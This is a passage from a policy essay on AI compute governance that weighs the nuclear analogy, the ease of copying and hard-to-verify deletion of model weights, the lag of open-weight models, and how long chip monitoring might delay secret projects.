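The comparison with uranium is weakest once a model exists. A state that obtains a nuclear weapon design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium and learn to build the device. Much of what its engineers need is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and can't be fully written down. Iran took 19 years to go from foreign blueprints to testing its first complete cascade. Sastry and colleagues accept that designs alone are often not enough for a state to acquire a bomb, and note that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights.

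A model's weights contain the results of its training, so anyone who has the file needs only the few chips required to run the model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second. Running the model takes some technical skill, but far less than training it.

The need for tacit knowledge may still protect against some misuse. A person with a model that explains how to grow a virus would also need a laboratory and practice in using it, while a model that can break into computer networks requires no comparable facilities or skill from its owner.

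Giving up weights is also much harder to verify than giving up uranium. Inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium a state hands over and compare the result with their accounts. A developer who deletes a model can't prove that no copy remains. Training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem and concludes that governments would find it far easier to prevent dangerous models from being trained than to contain them afterwards.

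Companies already publish the weights of very capable models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. The lead can be shorter than expected. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, although general benchmarks are only indirect evidence of cyber capabilities.

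If a dangerous model's weights became public, a count of chips would no longer show who could use the model, but it would still show roughly how many copies a country could run at once. The number of copies matters for a government that wants to automate its army or its research, but much less for a criminal who needs only one.

### How much time monitoring could buy

Supporters can reply that developers with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too, so the most capable systems should still use the most computing. Scher and Thiergart call this the "performance effect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, in two years a leading developer would use the equivalent of 800,000 of today's chips, while a secret project with 3,600 could reproduce the model that takes 32,000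 now.

Epoch AI's study of distillation supports the reply. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that any mix of invention, imitation and distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier. The four-month lag of open models is some evidence against this, since a tenfold disadvantage should mean a lag of about a year at the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates. But companies' total computing budgets may differ by more than their largest training runs do, and developers may have tuned some open models to do well on the tests.

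Sastry and colleagues regard compute policy as a way of influencing when an ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it does. The delay is easy to estimate in the chip example. Suppose that a monitored developer trains the dangerous model with 32,000 chips, keeps the weights secret, and that inspectors can find any hidden group above a certain size. A secret project just below that size would have to wait until algorithms had improved enough for its smaller number of chips:

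| Largest group that could stay hidden | Delay at 2 times a year | At 3 times | At 10 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 20 months | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 chips | 5 years | 3 years | 18 months | 11 months |
| 100 chips | 8 years | 5 years | 2½ years | 18 months |

At any of these rates, inspectors who could find groups of 1,000 chips would gain about three times as much warning as those who could find only groups of 10,000. The true delay might be longer, because many algorithmic advances help small training runs less than large ones. Distillation would shorten the delay, and it would end if someone stole the model's weights.

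Governments could use such a delay to repair software, stockpile medical equipment or negotiate. Six months is very little time for any of these, but three years might be enough to get a lot done.

A permanent cap on training would not preserve the delay by itself. Lawful developers using 32,000 chips would also get better models every year and eventually reach abilities the cap was supposed to prevent.

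### What researchers would need to measure

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs. Knowing all the other inputs to Tadepalli's model would together remove 24%. A limit on training depends more directly on the corresponding rate for training. Published estimates of that rate range from less than 2 to 60 times a year.

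AI companies could narrow that range with records they already have. They know how much computing each model took, including the later stages of training, for which there is little public data. Barnett wants governments to require reports on companies' AI abilities and stocks of hardware. Adding confidential figures on training would be useful, provided that the companies tested old and new models the same way and listed any data that came from another model.

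Experiments could show whether the same progress is available to a secret project. Researchers could test the extrapolation to 10²³ operations by repeating the comparisons between old and new algorithms with runs much larger than 10¹⁸ operations. They could also give a team 1,000 chips for a year and measure how much better a model it could train at the end than at the start. Running this test both with and without access to published methods and distillation would show how much a secret project depends on what others release.

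The tests would have to include the abilities governments fear. A general index can show that open models are four months behind on average, but not how long they take to match a closed model at finding flaws in software or planning work with a virus. For each ability, evaluators could record when a leading model first had it, how much computing power that model used during the test, and when a model that runs on a few chips could first do the same. Governments would then have a measured delay for each danger. Barnett warns that current benchmarks are a poor guide to risk and that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so even good measurements might come too late for the first dangerous model.
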